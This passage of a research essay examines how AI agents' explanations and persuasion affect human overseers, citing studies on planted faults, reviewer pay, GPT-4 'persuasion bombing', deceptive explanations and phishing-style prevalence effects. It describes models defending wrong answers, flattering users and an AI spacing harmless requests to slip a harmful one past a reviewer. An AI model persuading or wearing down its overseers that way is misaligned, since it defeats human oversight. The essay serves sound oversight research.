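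Many other remedies have failed. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* reports six experiments that showed people where they had or hadn't looked. Only one found a benefit, and it disappeared in a near-exact repeat. Becker and colleagues list more failures, such as making people wait before they answer. They also list filming people, which improved detection in general but didn't reduce the extra misses that occur when targets are rare.

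Planting known targets has worked better. Airports do this with threat image projection, which adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to X-rays of real bags. Screeners learn at once when they have found one. As Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, many countries require it, and it also helps identify screeners who miss too much. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must retrain.

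Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students searched 250 displays of Ls for a T, which appeared in a tenth of them. The students found more of the real Ts when the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, whether in a single block or scattered throughout. The effect was large by the usual standards, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

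The signal detection model used earlier gives an estimate of how much planting faults could help an overseer. With a sensitivity of 2, an overseer who tries to minimise errors catches only 10% of faults when one item in a hundred is faulty. Adding ten planted faults to every hundred items makes 11 items in 110 faulty. If the overseer treats real and planted faults alike, they catch 46% of both. However, they also have ten more items to review, and they stop 1.8% of sound items instead of 0.05%.

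The overseer probably won't treat all faults alike. When Becker and colleagues had students search for both Ts and Os, planting mostly one letter mainly helped them find that letter. Eye tracking showed that students looked more at shapes resembling the more common letter, without inspecting more of the display. So planting syntax errors may mainly teach a reviewer to find syntax errors. Airport screeners could similarly learn to spot the fakes, because some projected images look unrealistic. An organisation worried that an AI will argue for faulty work would also need to plant faults accompanied by a convincing case for approval. Nobody seems to have tested this on overseers of AI.

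Planted faults are not always the best use of people's time either. In a laboratory study of breast cancer screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted faults did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

### What Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose

Mitchell and colleagues collect these ideas and many others into an inventory for people who build or use AI agents. Their position paper, which reports no experiment of its own, argues that overseeing AI wears away the skills that oversight needs. They worry in particular about a feedback loop in which tired overseers approve whatever reads well, developers treat the approvals as a sign of success, and training then rewards agents for writing confident summaries that are easy to skim. This could happen without anyone intending it. If it does, agents' explanations will become better suited to bored readers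 over time, which would count against the view that boredom protects overseers from persuasion.

The evidence for their proposals varies a great deal:

| Proposal | What it involves | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-commitment | Overseers record their own view before seeing the agent's | Forcing of this kind had mixed results with AI advice; untried against an AI that argues |
| Reasoning probes | Questions such as which assumption an approval rests on | No reliable gain over the control group in the study by Ghosh and colleagues |
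| Canaries | Known errors planted in the agent's output | Planted targets help in visual search, mostly with similar targets |
| Enforced breaks | Limits on the length of a session | Tested on watching simple displays |
| Rotation | Moves between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted work | No measured effect reported |
| Role separation | Checkers who don't benefit from approval | No measured effect reported |
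| Evidence-seeking signatures | Tracking whether overseers still ask for information when stakes rise | New and untested |
| Style-fatigue analysis | Tracking whether an agent's writing changes as its overseer tires | New and untested |

The last two proposals concern persuasion most directly. If an agent's messages became smoother late in the afternoon, when its overseer was getting tired, that would be a useful warning even if nobody could tell which message had misled the overseer.

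Other items in the inventory are meant to save attention rather than stimulate it. An organisation can let agents do harmless things without asking, group related changes for review, and automate checks that need no judgment. This seems sensible because many of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues skim permission requests. Mitchell and colleagues also want overseers to practise their work without AI, so that they can still recognise a bad result.

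They acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job. For example, a reviewer whose employer tracks reading time can leave a file open without reading it. They recommend using several measures at once because they don't expect any single one to be enough, but this makes it harder to find out which ones work.

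### Eight tutors and an AI teaching assistant

Laboratory studies last about an hour, but overseers do the job for months. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for a three-month lecture period. An AI assistant helped 159 students with statistics exercises, and each tutor had to review at least five of these conversations a week and comment on the AI's behavior.

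The tutors found the work repetitive and doubted it did any good. One compared it to a chore and said it was time-consuming "for the wrong reasons", since a tutor's job was to help students. The tutors mentioned it less and less in their weekly meetings.

In the ninth week, Faas and colleagues made six changes to the interface. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them for later, share them with one another, send messages to students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also revised the AI's instructions once, based on the tutors' requests.

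The tutors liked the filter and the sharing page best. The filter let them choose the more interesting conversations, and sharing gave them a sense of community. Ratings of mastery, which includes knowing one's role and seeing results, rose for everyone except one person, whose rating stayed the same. But almost everyone rated the task as sociable as before or less so, and ratings of how tolerable it was fell somewhat. The tutors were still unsure whether their comments changed anything, which was reasonable given that there had been only one update in three months.

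The changes ran for only about three weeks with eight people and no comparison group. More importantly, Faas and colleagues measured how good the work was for the tutors, not how many of the AI's mistakes they caught. The two could differ because a tutor who uses the filter to pick stimulating conversations will miss faults in the dull ones.

The study also found that, apart from any problem with attention, the tutors gave contradictory feedback because nobody had decided how the assistant should behave. An overseer who judges the work before reading the AI's arguments needs a standard to judge it by. Without one, the overseer may rely on the AI's own account of what a good answer looks like.

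Some tutors enjoyed learning from the AI's answers, which made the work more rewarding. But Faas and colleagues warn that people who learn a subject from the system they are checking become less able to judge it independently.

### Why checking gets dearer as AI improves

All these practices assume that an organisation can get people to do the checking. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises an argument by two of the business school's professors, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, that this gets harder as AI gets better. They call it the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, give a formal version, which runs roughly as follows:

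1. An employer can find out whether an output was right, but can't see how carefully anyone checked it. So it pays the reviewer an amount R for each right output.
2. If the AI is wrong with probability p, a reviewer who approves everything without looking still earns R(1 − p) per item on average.
3. A reviewer who checks thoroughly and corrects every fault earns R. Checking therefore adds only Rp.
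4. If a check costs the reviewer c in time and effort, it is worth doing only when Rp is at least c. The employer has to offer at least c/p.
5. The employer pays this for every right output, including all those that would have been right anyway.

Suppose that a careful check costs the reviewer $1 in effort. The third column of this table shows how costly a fault must be before the employer gains by paying for checks in this way. The last column shows the same threshold if the employer could see the effort and simply pay $1 for it:

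| AI's error rate | Pay needed per right output | Cost of a fault that justifies this pay | Cost that would justify paying for visible effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $100 | $10 |
| 1% | $100 | $10,000 | $100 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

When the AI becomes ten times as reliable, the pay needed rises tenfold while each check prevents a tenth as much harm, so the third column rises a hundredfold from one row to the next. According to Wharton, a rational firm might respond by delaying the better AI, using it unchecked and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a worse AI that keeps people alert.

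Some evidence suggests that people check work less carefully when they have a better AI. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins describes an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI systems of differing quality to help them assess résumés. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with the worse AI were more critical and improved with practice.

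More complicated bonuses don't remove the problem. Yin and colleagues prove that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of keeping reviewers at work grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. The proof also covers random spot checks and pay for agreeing with other reviewers. But the minimum cost they derive for these more general schemes rises much more slowly than c/p. For reviewers who care only about their average pay, it triples as the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, while simple pay per correct output rises a hundredfold. The true cost could be higher than this minimum.

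The reasoning also assumes that pay can't fall below zero. A $100 fine for each missed fault would motivate a reviewer as much as a $100 bonus for each correct output, at far lower cost to the employer. Few people would accept such a contract, but the threat of losing a job or a professional licence has a similar effect. Reviewers also don't work only for money, but Wharton doubts that professional norms alone can sustain attention when AI rarely fails. Wartime airmen missed submarines on their radar screens even though they certainly had reasons besides pay to care.

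A better reply is to pay reviewers for catching planted faults, which Yin and colleagues call sentinels. If one item in 20 contains a planted fault and catching it earns $20, a check is worth $1 on average to a reviewer who can't tell which items contain one. The employer pays about $1 per item, plus the cost of making the faults. The AI's own error rate doesn't affect these amounts, so the price stays the same however good the AI becomes.

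This is an elegant answer to the problem of pay, but Yin and colleagues tested it only on simulated reviewers, who respond to money exactly as the theory assumes. It also has the same weakness that Becker's students revealed. A bonus for finding planted faults encourages people to look for similar faults, and a capable AI trying to deceive its overseer would avoid those.

Alternatively, Wharton suggests using AI that is predictably good at some tasks and predictably bad at others. Reviewers could then concentrate on the tasks where it tends to fail. That would help with ordinary faults, but less with an AI that chose where to fail.

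### When the explanation is part of the evidence

An AI's explanation may contain something the overseer needs, such as the good advice Grigorev's agent gave him, which he rejected. A rule against reading explanations would hide such information too.

Suppose that hiding the AI's explanations removes enough real evidence to lower an overseer's sensitivity from 2 to 1.5, and that the criterion stays midway between the averages for sound and faulty items. The overseer then catches 77% of the faults that the AI defends with arguments, up from 69%, but only 77% of other faults, down from 84%. The overseer also stops 23% of sound items, up from 16%. With these invented numbers, hiding explanations catches more faults overall only if the AI argues for at least 45% of them. If most faults come with no argument, as seems likely today, hiding explanations would do more harm than good.

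One reply is to delay the AI's explanation, as in sequential unmasking, so that overseers lose nothing they need. They would still face the argument, but only after recording their own judgment.

Another reply is to show overseers only the parts of the AI's arguments that make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A line number, a failing test or a link to the relevant rule meets that condition, but an assurance that a change is routine doesn't. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes a similar proposal called evaluative AI, in which the system lists evidence for and against each option but recommends none. The paper also cites a question-answering study in which people relied less on wrong answers when the AI listed its sources.

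These replies work best when the evidence comes from somewhere other than the AI. Terraform prints the list of what a command will delete, and the agent can't reword it. But an agent that writes code usually also writes the comments and function names, and often the tests, all of which can make bad code look good. An AI that lists evidence on both sides can pick weak points for one side, as Rushing's imagined adviser did. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking an agent's summary against the raw log of its actions, which may be the most practical use for the summary.

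Some work, though, consists of little besides the AI's account. The tutors' assistant produced only explanations, so the tutors had to read them to judge it. A recommendation about whom to trust or which strategy to follow consists mostly of reasons, and a reviewer who ignores them sees only the conclusion. Breaking the work into smaller pieces can help. *AI Watchdog* mentions a study in which people were better able to check an AI's data analysis when they saw it as a series of editable goals and assumptions. But the AI chooses how to divide the work and which assumptions to list, and an overseer who suspects that one is missing may have only the AI to ask.

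## Does questioning a persuasive AI protect or expose the overseer?

An overseer who doubts an AI's explanation will often ask it a question. Grigorev could have asked his agent how it knew that the state file listed only the new resources. Some people expect such questions to expose the flaw, as a good cross-examination does. If they are right, an overseer who is too bored to ask gives up a safeguard. Others think that overseer is better off, because they expect every question to give the AI another chance to persuade.

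### How AIs respond when people push back

The second expectation draws heavily on "GenAI as a Power Persuader", a study of management consultants by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and four colleagues. Consultants at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that the researchers followed 72 consultants who tried to validate the model's suggestions, logged 4,339 prompts, and classified the persuasive tactics in its replies.

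GPT-4's replies escalated in three steps, a pattern the researchers call "persuasion bombing". When a consultant first questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 gave more statistics and information to support it. If the consultant kept pushing, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but stuck to its conclusion. After further questions, it used a wider mix of appeals to its own credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. One reply apologised for the confusion and suggested that the consultant had failed to supply any financial data.

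Other accounts of the study give 244 consultants instead of 72. The larger number appears in Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026) and in *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You*, a newsletter from Skills4Good AI, which sells training in checking AI output. EDRM's *Report on the First Scientific Experiment* (2024) also gives 244 as the number of BCG consultants in a Harvard Business School experiment on AI and professional work. Probably 244 people took part and 72 of them tried to check the model's answers, but none of these accounts explains how the numbers are related.

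The newsletter also reports 132 validation attempts. If 72 people made them, they averaged fewer than two each, and at most 30 people could have made three or more. So unless a single attempt usually included several challenges, the evidence for the later steps of the escalation comes from a fairly small group.

A bigger limitation is that the study is about the model's rhetoric. Randazzo says that people accept the output because the AI has persuaded them or worn them down, but Walsh gives no figure for how many consultants changed their minds. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* says only that the flood of unrequested data "could" overwhelm users. To show that questioning exposes people, the researchers would need to compare the consultants with similar consultants who had not questioned the model.

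It also matters whether GPT-4 was right. An adviser with a correct answer should defend it, and giving more evidence when asked is not suspicious. The replies are a problem if the model argued just as hard for its wrong answers, and Walsh says that it did defend wrong suggestions. The education writer Stephen Downes doubts that the task had a correct answer, and points out that people also defend their work when told to validate it. He also notes that the model dates from 2023. Overseers now deal with much more advanced systems, which may argue better, concede more readily, or both.

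An AI can also go wrong by shifting towards the user's view. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), 266 people either read fixed statements on a controversial topic or debated it with a chatbot with its own position. The participants' reported opinions hardly changed, but the chatbot's position moved a long way towards theirs during the conversation, and further when the researchers had personalised the chatbot.

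An AI that gives way to anyone who argues is no easier to check than one that never gives way. Grigorev's agent correctly recommended a separate Terraform project but went along with him when he disagreed. If he had taken its compliance as a sign that his own plan was sound, questioning the agent would have made him more confident in a mistake.

These exchanges can go badly even when nobody has instructed the model to be persuasive. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) audited five models for persuasive techniques in everyday conversations where people wanted information or advice, and compared the replies with answers from people on Reddit. Like the consultant study, their audit describes what models write but does not establish how far readers change their minds.

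### Do objections protect the person who makes them?

If silently thinking of objections helps people resist a message, typing them out should help too. The best evidence for this comes from experiments by Geoff Tomaino and S. Jung, which *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some of them that their partner was an AI and others that it was another participant. In fact, a language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue for the opposite of each person's initial view.

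People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, often because they thought it had no real opinions or had fixed ones. People apparently saw little point in arguing with an AI they didn't expect to persuade.

This favours the engaged overseer. Someone who thinks an agent's view is hard-coded may not bother to object, and may end up agreeing as a result. But Tomaino and Jung varied what people believed about their partner, not how much they argued. People might also argue less with an AI because they assume it knows more, and that assumption would by itself make them agree more. The topics also had no right answers, so changing one's mind wasn't a mistake.

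An objection may change the other side's mind, and it may help the person who makes it hold on to their own view. Only the first effect requires sending the objection. An overseer who writes "how does it know these are all temporary?" in a private note has done the thinking that seems to protect people, without prompting the AI to write another few hundred words. Avoiding that reply could help if, as Hackenburg and colleagues found, much of an AI's persuasive advantage comes from supplying large amounts of information quickly. Nobody seems to have compared private objections with sent ones, though.

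Longer conversations with an AI are sometimes associated with worse answers. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues in which people answered difficult questions with a chatbot's help. People working with the chatbot had done better than people alone or the chatbot alone, and Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the model had contributed to this.

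The transcripts don't fit that explanation very well. In 399 attempts at factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. Each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer, and people did best on questions where they sent no messages. On a second set of questions, about long stories that people had no time to read in full, the number of messages had no clear relationship with accuracy.

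People probably ask more when a question is hard, so the figures don't show that asking did harm. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy does better than either the person or the model alone, but it involves almost no checking. It also becomes weaker oversight as AI improves, because the person knows better than the model on fewer questions.

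Recchia and colleagues then ran their own small experiment with 192 people, who each discussed four hard two-choice questions with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who talked to it were right 69% of the time, so they would have done better to copy its answers. Another group also read the model's arguments for both options and scored 73%, not reliably different from the model's own score.

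People would get the same 69% by overruling the model at random on 12% of questions. In every 100 questions, they would change nine right answers to wrong ones and correct three wrong answers. The participants may have chosen better than at random and overruled the model more often, but there is no sign that the conversations helped them identify its mistakes.

### What careful reading catches

An overseer can also engage with an AI's case by reading it closely without replying. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested how well people cope with false explanations. The 589 participants each rated 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia, from "definitely false" to "definitely true". After each rating, an AI gave its own verdict, sometimes honestly and sometimes not, and participants could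 revise their rating. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation.

False explanations shifted people's beliefs more than false verdicts alone did, which fits the idea of keeping the AI's arguments away from overseers. False explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones, perhaps partly because many people already leaned toward the right answer, so honest explanations had less to change.

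People who scored well on cognitive reflection, the tendency to question the first answer that comes to mind, were not necessarily safer, and neither were people who trusted AI less. These are lasting traits, so the result is only indirect evidence about attention, but it suggests that being thoughtful isn't enough to protect a reviewer.

Participants did find an explanation less credible when its conclusion didn't follow from its premises. Suppose an agent wants to delete a database table and argues that the table is small, so deleting it is safe. A careful overseer will notice that size has nothing to do with safety. If the agent instead argues that no program has read the table for a year, and that the company deletes such tables, the conclusion follows. But the first premise may still be false, and the overseer needs the database's access log to check it, because rereading the argument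 won't help.

So careful reading helps people catch bad logic but does little to help them spot false premises. As AI gets better at reasoning, bad logic should make up a smaller share of the errors in its explanations. Careful readers should then have less of an advantage over careless ones, unless they also look things up.

People can be careful, motivated and fully involved in a conversation and still come away with false beliefs. In February 2025, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues ran a quiz experiment with 1,242 Americans (*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, 2025). A fifth of the quiz takers worked alone, and the rest discussed each question with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both kinds of persuader tried to steer them towards the right answer on some randomly chosen questions and the wrong answer on the others.

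The quiz had ten questions, each with two possible answers. One trivia question was whether Ederle was the surname of the first man to swim the English Channel (Gertrude Ederle was the first woman). Other questions paired a true answer with an invented one, or asked for forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. Quiz takers and their partners each had to send at least two messages per question. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders won a £10 bonus, twice the basic fee.

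Claude persuaded quiz takers more often than the human persuaders did, whether it argued for right or wrong answers. Quiz takers' accuracy and earnings rose when it argued for right answers and fell when it argued for wrong ones. They had money at stake, at least two minutes for each question, and a warning that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful".

That is strong evidence against the idea that engagement is enough. But the researchers banned web searches and AI tools, so quiz takers who had doubts could only consult their own memory or the persuader. An overseer who can open the log or run the code is much better placed to check a claim. Ignoring Claude wouldn't clearly have helped the quiz takers either, because they would have lost its help on the questions where it was honest.

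Conversation doesn't seem to favour the truth in general. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), people described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. The model could talk people into these theories as well as out of them.

### Asking the author and testing the claim

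The researchers who studied the BCG consultants recommend checking facts outside the chat. According to Walsh, they also advise training employees to spot persuasive tactics, asking the model for neutral, academic answers, and using other AI systems as "judges" to criticise the model's output.

The advice to leave the chat makes sense because asking an AI to justify a claim is different from testing it. A question is informative only if the answer would probably have been different had the claim been false. If a model defends right and wrong answers equally well, its defense of an answer should not make an overseer more confident in that answer. An overseer can get better evidence by running an agent's deletion command on a copy of the database, because a bad command will delete the wrong things whatever the agent has written about it.

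But leaving the chat is not always enough. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 British freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation into or out of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then saw GPT-4's answer, with a note that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and revised their estimates. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI and gave a last estimate.

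GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. After an average of about 16 hours of research each, participants were right on 73% or 74%, depending on their group, about the same as if they had copied GPT-4's answers.

The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, including on the 12 questions it got wrong. When participants described their reasoning, many treated finding nothing against the answer as support for it. One, who had struggled with a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

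Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. That seems plausible, but everyone in the experiment saw GPT-4's answer before starting their research, so there is no comparison group that searched without it. It is also reasonable to become slightly more confident after a search that turns up no problems. Participants' research still helped somewhat, because the odds they gave to GPT-4's answer rose about twice as much when it was right as when it was wrong.

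How much more confident should a search make someone? Suppose, as in this experiment, that the AI is right 75% of the time. The pass rates in this table are invented, but they show how much the type of check matters:

| Check, and what counts as passing | Passes if the AI is right | Passes if the AI is wrong | Chance the AI is right after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the AI to justify its answer; it gives a good defence | 95% | 90% | 76% |
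| Search a subject one doesn't know; nothing contradicts the answer | 95% | 80% | 78% |
| Run a test that a wrong answer usually fails | 95% | 20% | 93% |

The second check uses sources outside the chat but is hardly better than the first. A layperson who reads about surgery for 20 minutes will often miss the fact that refutes a wrong answer, so failing to find one is only weak evidence that the answer is right. The overseer errs by feeling as reassured after the first two checks as they should feel only after the third.

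Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of these suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The suggestions didn't improve accuracy. In the first wave, people who received them did slightly worse than the others (72% against 74%), although the second wave showed no such difference. These participants were using outside sources, but the AI was choosing what they looked for. An agent that gives its overseer a list of things to verify could have the same effect without intending to mislead.

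An overseer can avoid some of this by deciding what would count as evidence against a claim before looking for any, and by forming a first judgment before seeing the AI's answer. Expertise should also help. Recchia and colleagues say the bias might be weaker with expert judges, and an engineer checking a database command is much closer to being an expert judge than a freelancer translating Lojban is.

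Using other AI systems as judges would spare people some of the work. But researchers have found confirmation bias in language models too, as Recchia and colleagues mention, so an AI judge that sees the first model's answer may also be too easily convinced. In debate, a related idea, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The opposing AI then does the questioning, and it doesn't tire or hold back out of politeness. Recchia and colleagues cite two studies in which debate led to better decisions than hearing from a single AI, when that AI argued for the right answer only half the time. They know of no public test in which human judges using debate or anything similar did better than people who just heard a leading model argue for its own chosen answer, which is a hard standard to beat when the model is usually right.

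### An experiment that varies attention

Tomaino and Jung varied people's beliefs about their partner, Danry and colleagues varied explanations, and Schoenegger and colleagues varied the persuader. None varied how much attention people had to spare, so their results provide little evidence about whether a bored overseer would have done better or worse than an alert one.

Recchia and colleagues cite a 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that mental load makes automation bias worse. They also suspect that their research questions added to participants' mental load and led some to work through the list mechanically. This suggests that busy people defer more, but people can defer to a machine without accepting its arguments.

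The other finding hints at the opposite. Schoenegger and colleagues found that Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on. They suggest that people may have learned to recognise its style, or that the novelty of a fluent, confident partner wore off. People's attention may also have drifted during the session, which lasted about half an hour, so that they took in less of what Claude wrote. If so, disengagement made them harder to persuade. The quiz can't separate these explanations.

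A better experiment would have people review changes that a coding agent wants to make to a database. The researchers would prepare each faulty change in two versions, identical except that one comes with the agent's case for approval, and do the same for the sound changes. They would then vary two things at random:

- attention, by having some people start fresh and others start after an hour of routine approvals, or with a second task to do at the same time
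- contact with the AI, by showing some people only the proposed change, giving others the agent's explanation, letting others question the agent, and giving a last group a copy of the database to test the change on.

The researchers can measure how often reviewers miss ordinary faults by recording the share of faulty changes they approve when nobody has argued for the changes. If that share rises when the agent argues for the changes, the increase measures persuasion. The researchers would also need to count how many sound changes reviewers refuse, and to ask reviewers afterwards what the agent had claimed, to learn whether tired reviewers took in the argument at all.

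The extra approvals should fall when reviewers are tired if disengagement protects them, but rise if half-listening is the danger. If questioning exposes reviewers, those who can question the agent should approve more of the argued faults than those who only read its explanation, and the gap should be widest among fresh reviewers, who have the energy to ask. If testing claims matters most, the group with a copy of the database should do best on both kinds of fault.

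Reviewers would have to be free to ignore the agent. Schoenegger and colleagues made people converse, which is sensible in a study of persuasion but prevents the disengagement that matters here. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI is extremely persuasive in studies but there is no evidence of this outside them. Forced conversation may explain part of this puzzle, since most people outside a study can close the window. Overseers are somewhere in between, because their job requires them to deal with the agent but not to read every word it writes.

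The experiment would be expensive. Suppose that arguing for a faulty change raises approvals by 15 percentage points among fresh reviewers and by 10 among tired ones. Researchers would need roughly 10,000 decisions about faulty changes to have an 80% chance of detecting that 5-point difference, even if every decision were independent of the others. That means about 1,000 people if each sees ten faulty changes, or about 10,000 if each reviews 100 changes and only one is faulty, which is closer to real work with a good agent. Researchers could reduce the cost by making faults more common, but people catch a larger share of faults when faults are common, so the results would probably make overseers look better than they are.

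## Do inattentive people approve or refuse?

Nobody has run such an experiment, so the closest evidence on how bored or busy people respond to requests comes from security failures, simulated phishing attacks and the records of companies that make coding agents. An overseer who ignores requests is hard to persuade to approve an action, but is also unlikely to stop one that goes ahead by default.

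Even if a system denies requests by default, inattention protects only as long as the person doesn't respond. Someone who wants a prompt to go away has to answer it, and if they aren't thinking about it, they will probably pick whichever answer lets them get on with what they were doing.

### Login prompts, help desks and alarms

Companies often ask employees to confirm logins on their phones, a precaution called multi-factor authentication. A login that nobody confirms fails, so employees ought to be able to ignore these prompts safely. According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), Lapsus$ and similar hacking groups got around this in 2021 and 2022 by sending employees one prompt after another, sometimes late at night, until they approved one.

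A bare login prompt contains no argument, so the attackers seem to have worn these employees down rather than persuaded them. Employees were safe if their phones were off, but not if they half-noticed the prompts. If a tired person approves 2% of prompts by mistake or out of annoyance, the chance of at least one approval is 18% after ten prompts and 64% after fifty. Cisco Talos, a security research group, reported that users accepting fraudulent login prompts were the underlying cause of 25% of the incidents its response team worked on in early 2024.

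In a few cases, the attackers also posed as help-desk staff in a chat and encouraged employees to approve the prompt. Those employees were paying attention and believed the lie. These cases seem to support the view that disengagement is protective, because an employee who never read the chat would not have seen the lie.

The attackers fooled real help desks too. They phoned support staff, pretended to be employees who needed new login details, and correctly answered security questions using information they had looked up beforehand. The staff listened, followed their routine, and reset the accounts. A bored clerk would probably have done the same, and a more attentive one would still have heard nothing wrong, because the callers' answers were correct.

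US law lets service providers hand over customer data at once when a life is in danger, so some members of Lapsus$ posed as police and sent forged emergency requests. An employee who left every such request in a queue would have foiled the fraud, but would also have delayed help for anyone in real danger. Employees who don't care may also be easier to bribe, and some of the attackers paid employees to approve logins. Lapsus$ offered employees at certain phone companies as much as $20,000 a week.

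Early on 28 July 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters broke into Y-12, a US nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, without needing to persuade the guards. They reached the building that holds most of the country's highly enriched uranium. According to the watchdog group POGO, they sang and chanted there until a single guard arrived 20 minutes later.

The alarms had worked, but the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found that one officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another officer checked the area with a camera that had the trespassers in view, but did not notice them. Officers who heard hammering on the outside wall took it for maintenance work. The first officer to drive up answered a phone call in the car. He later told investigators he noticed the trespassers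 only when they came over to surrender.

The officer who silenced the alarm was plainly inattentive. The others are harder to classify, since the camera operator was at least looking and the people who heard the hammering had an innocent explanation for it. A senior security official told the inspectors that false alarms and too many stopgap measures "may have led to complacency", but that is one person's guess. Equipment was also a problem, since a fixed camera covering that stretch of fence had been out of order for about six months.

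At Y-12, the outside wall worked whether or not anybody was watching, but an alarm had no effect unless a guard acted on it, so the guards' inattention helped the intruders.

### Frauds that leave no record

A strict rule stopped one of Lapsus$'s attempts. The group had got into a US phone company's internal tools and tried to take over the mobile accounts of people at the FBI and the Department of Defense, but those accounts had extra protections. The Cyber Safety Review Board does not say what the protections were, or whether an employee had to apply them. But a rule like this can work even if the employee on duty is bored or easily persuaded.

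The Board knew about this attempt only because the hackers shared screenshots among themselves and a journalist saw them. Otherwise it would probably have gone unrecorded, like most frauds that fail. The Board complains that companies chronically underreport even real incidents, and some known victims declined to take part in its review.

It would be even harder to find a case in which boredom defeated a fraud. If an employee never opens a fraudulent message, the attack fails and nobody learns that it happened. Official reports are therefore good evidence of how inattention leads to harm, but they can't show how often it helps.

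### Rare attacks and busy readers

In an experiment, researchers can count the attacks that fail as well as those that succeed. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave people a simulated clerical job with 300 emails. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails (3, 15 or 60 per person). Each attack was significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate, so each halving of the rate reduced accuracy by about the same amount.

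The experiment was small, and Kaspersky, a security company, points out that all 33 participants were students. If the three groups were the same size, the people in the 1% group faced only 33 attacks in total. But the result agrees with the experiments on rare targets in visual search.

As automatic filters remove more attacks, people become more likely to fall for the ones that get through. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox". They also consider whether someone could create this condition deliberately. An AI seeking approval for one harmful action could first make a long series of harmless requests, without needing to argue for any of them.

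The participants' job was to handle the emails, so they were less free to ignore one than most people are with their own inbox. A real phishing email usually has no effect if the reader ignores it. The results therefore apply more to an overseer who has to answer every request than to one who can let requests expire.

Being busy also seems to make people more vulnerable. In *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks*, Montañez, Golob and Xu (2020) reviewed research on why people fall for online fraud. They concluded that heavy workload, stress and low vigilance increase the risk, and that knowing about such attacks does not necessarily reduce it.

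Stress can narrow attention instead of just reducing it. A frightened reader may concentrate on the text of an alarming email and overlook the strange address it came from. An overseer in a hurry could likewise read an agent's urgent explanation and miss the name of the database in the command.

How much a distraction interferes also depends on what the other task is. Montañez and colleagues describe a 1975 experiment in which typists could accurately copy a written text while repeating a spoken message aloud. They did badly at both tasks when they had to type the spoken message and read the written one aloud. Listening to a meeting may therefore interfere less with reviewing code than reading messages does, though the typists didn't have to judge what they typed.

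There is less evidence on boredom. Montañez and colleagues suggest that people may become more likely to download malware as they work through an inbox, but present this as a question for future research. They also doubt how far the classic vigilance experiments apply to offices, because the tasks in those experiments were dull and undemanding, while office workers often have too much to do.

### What people do with an agent's requests

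A coding agent's permission request is like a login prompt in that nothing happens until the user approves it. But unlike ignoring a login prompt, which loses the developer nothing, ignoring the agent's request stops their own work, and approving it is the quickest way to start again.

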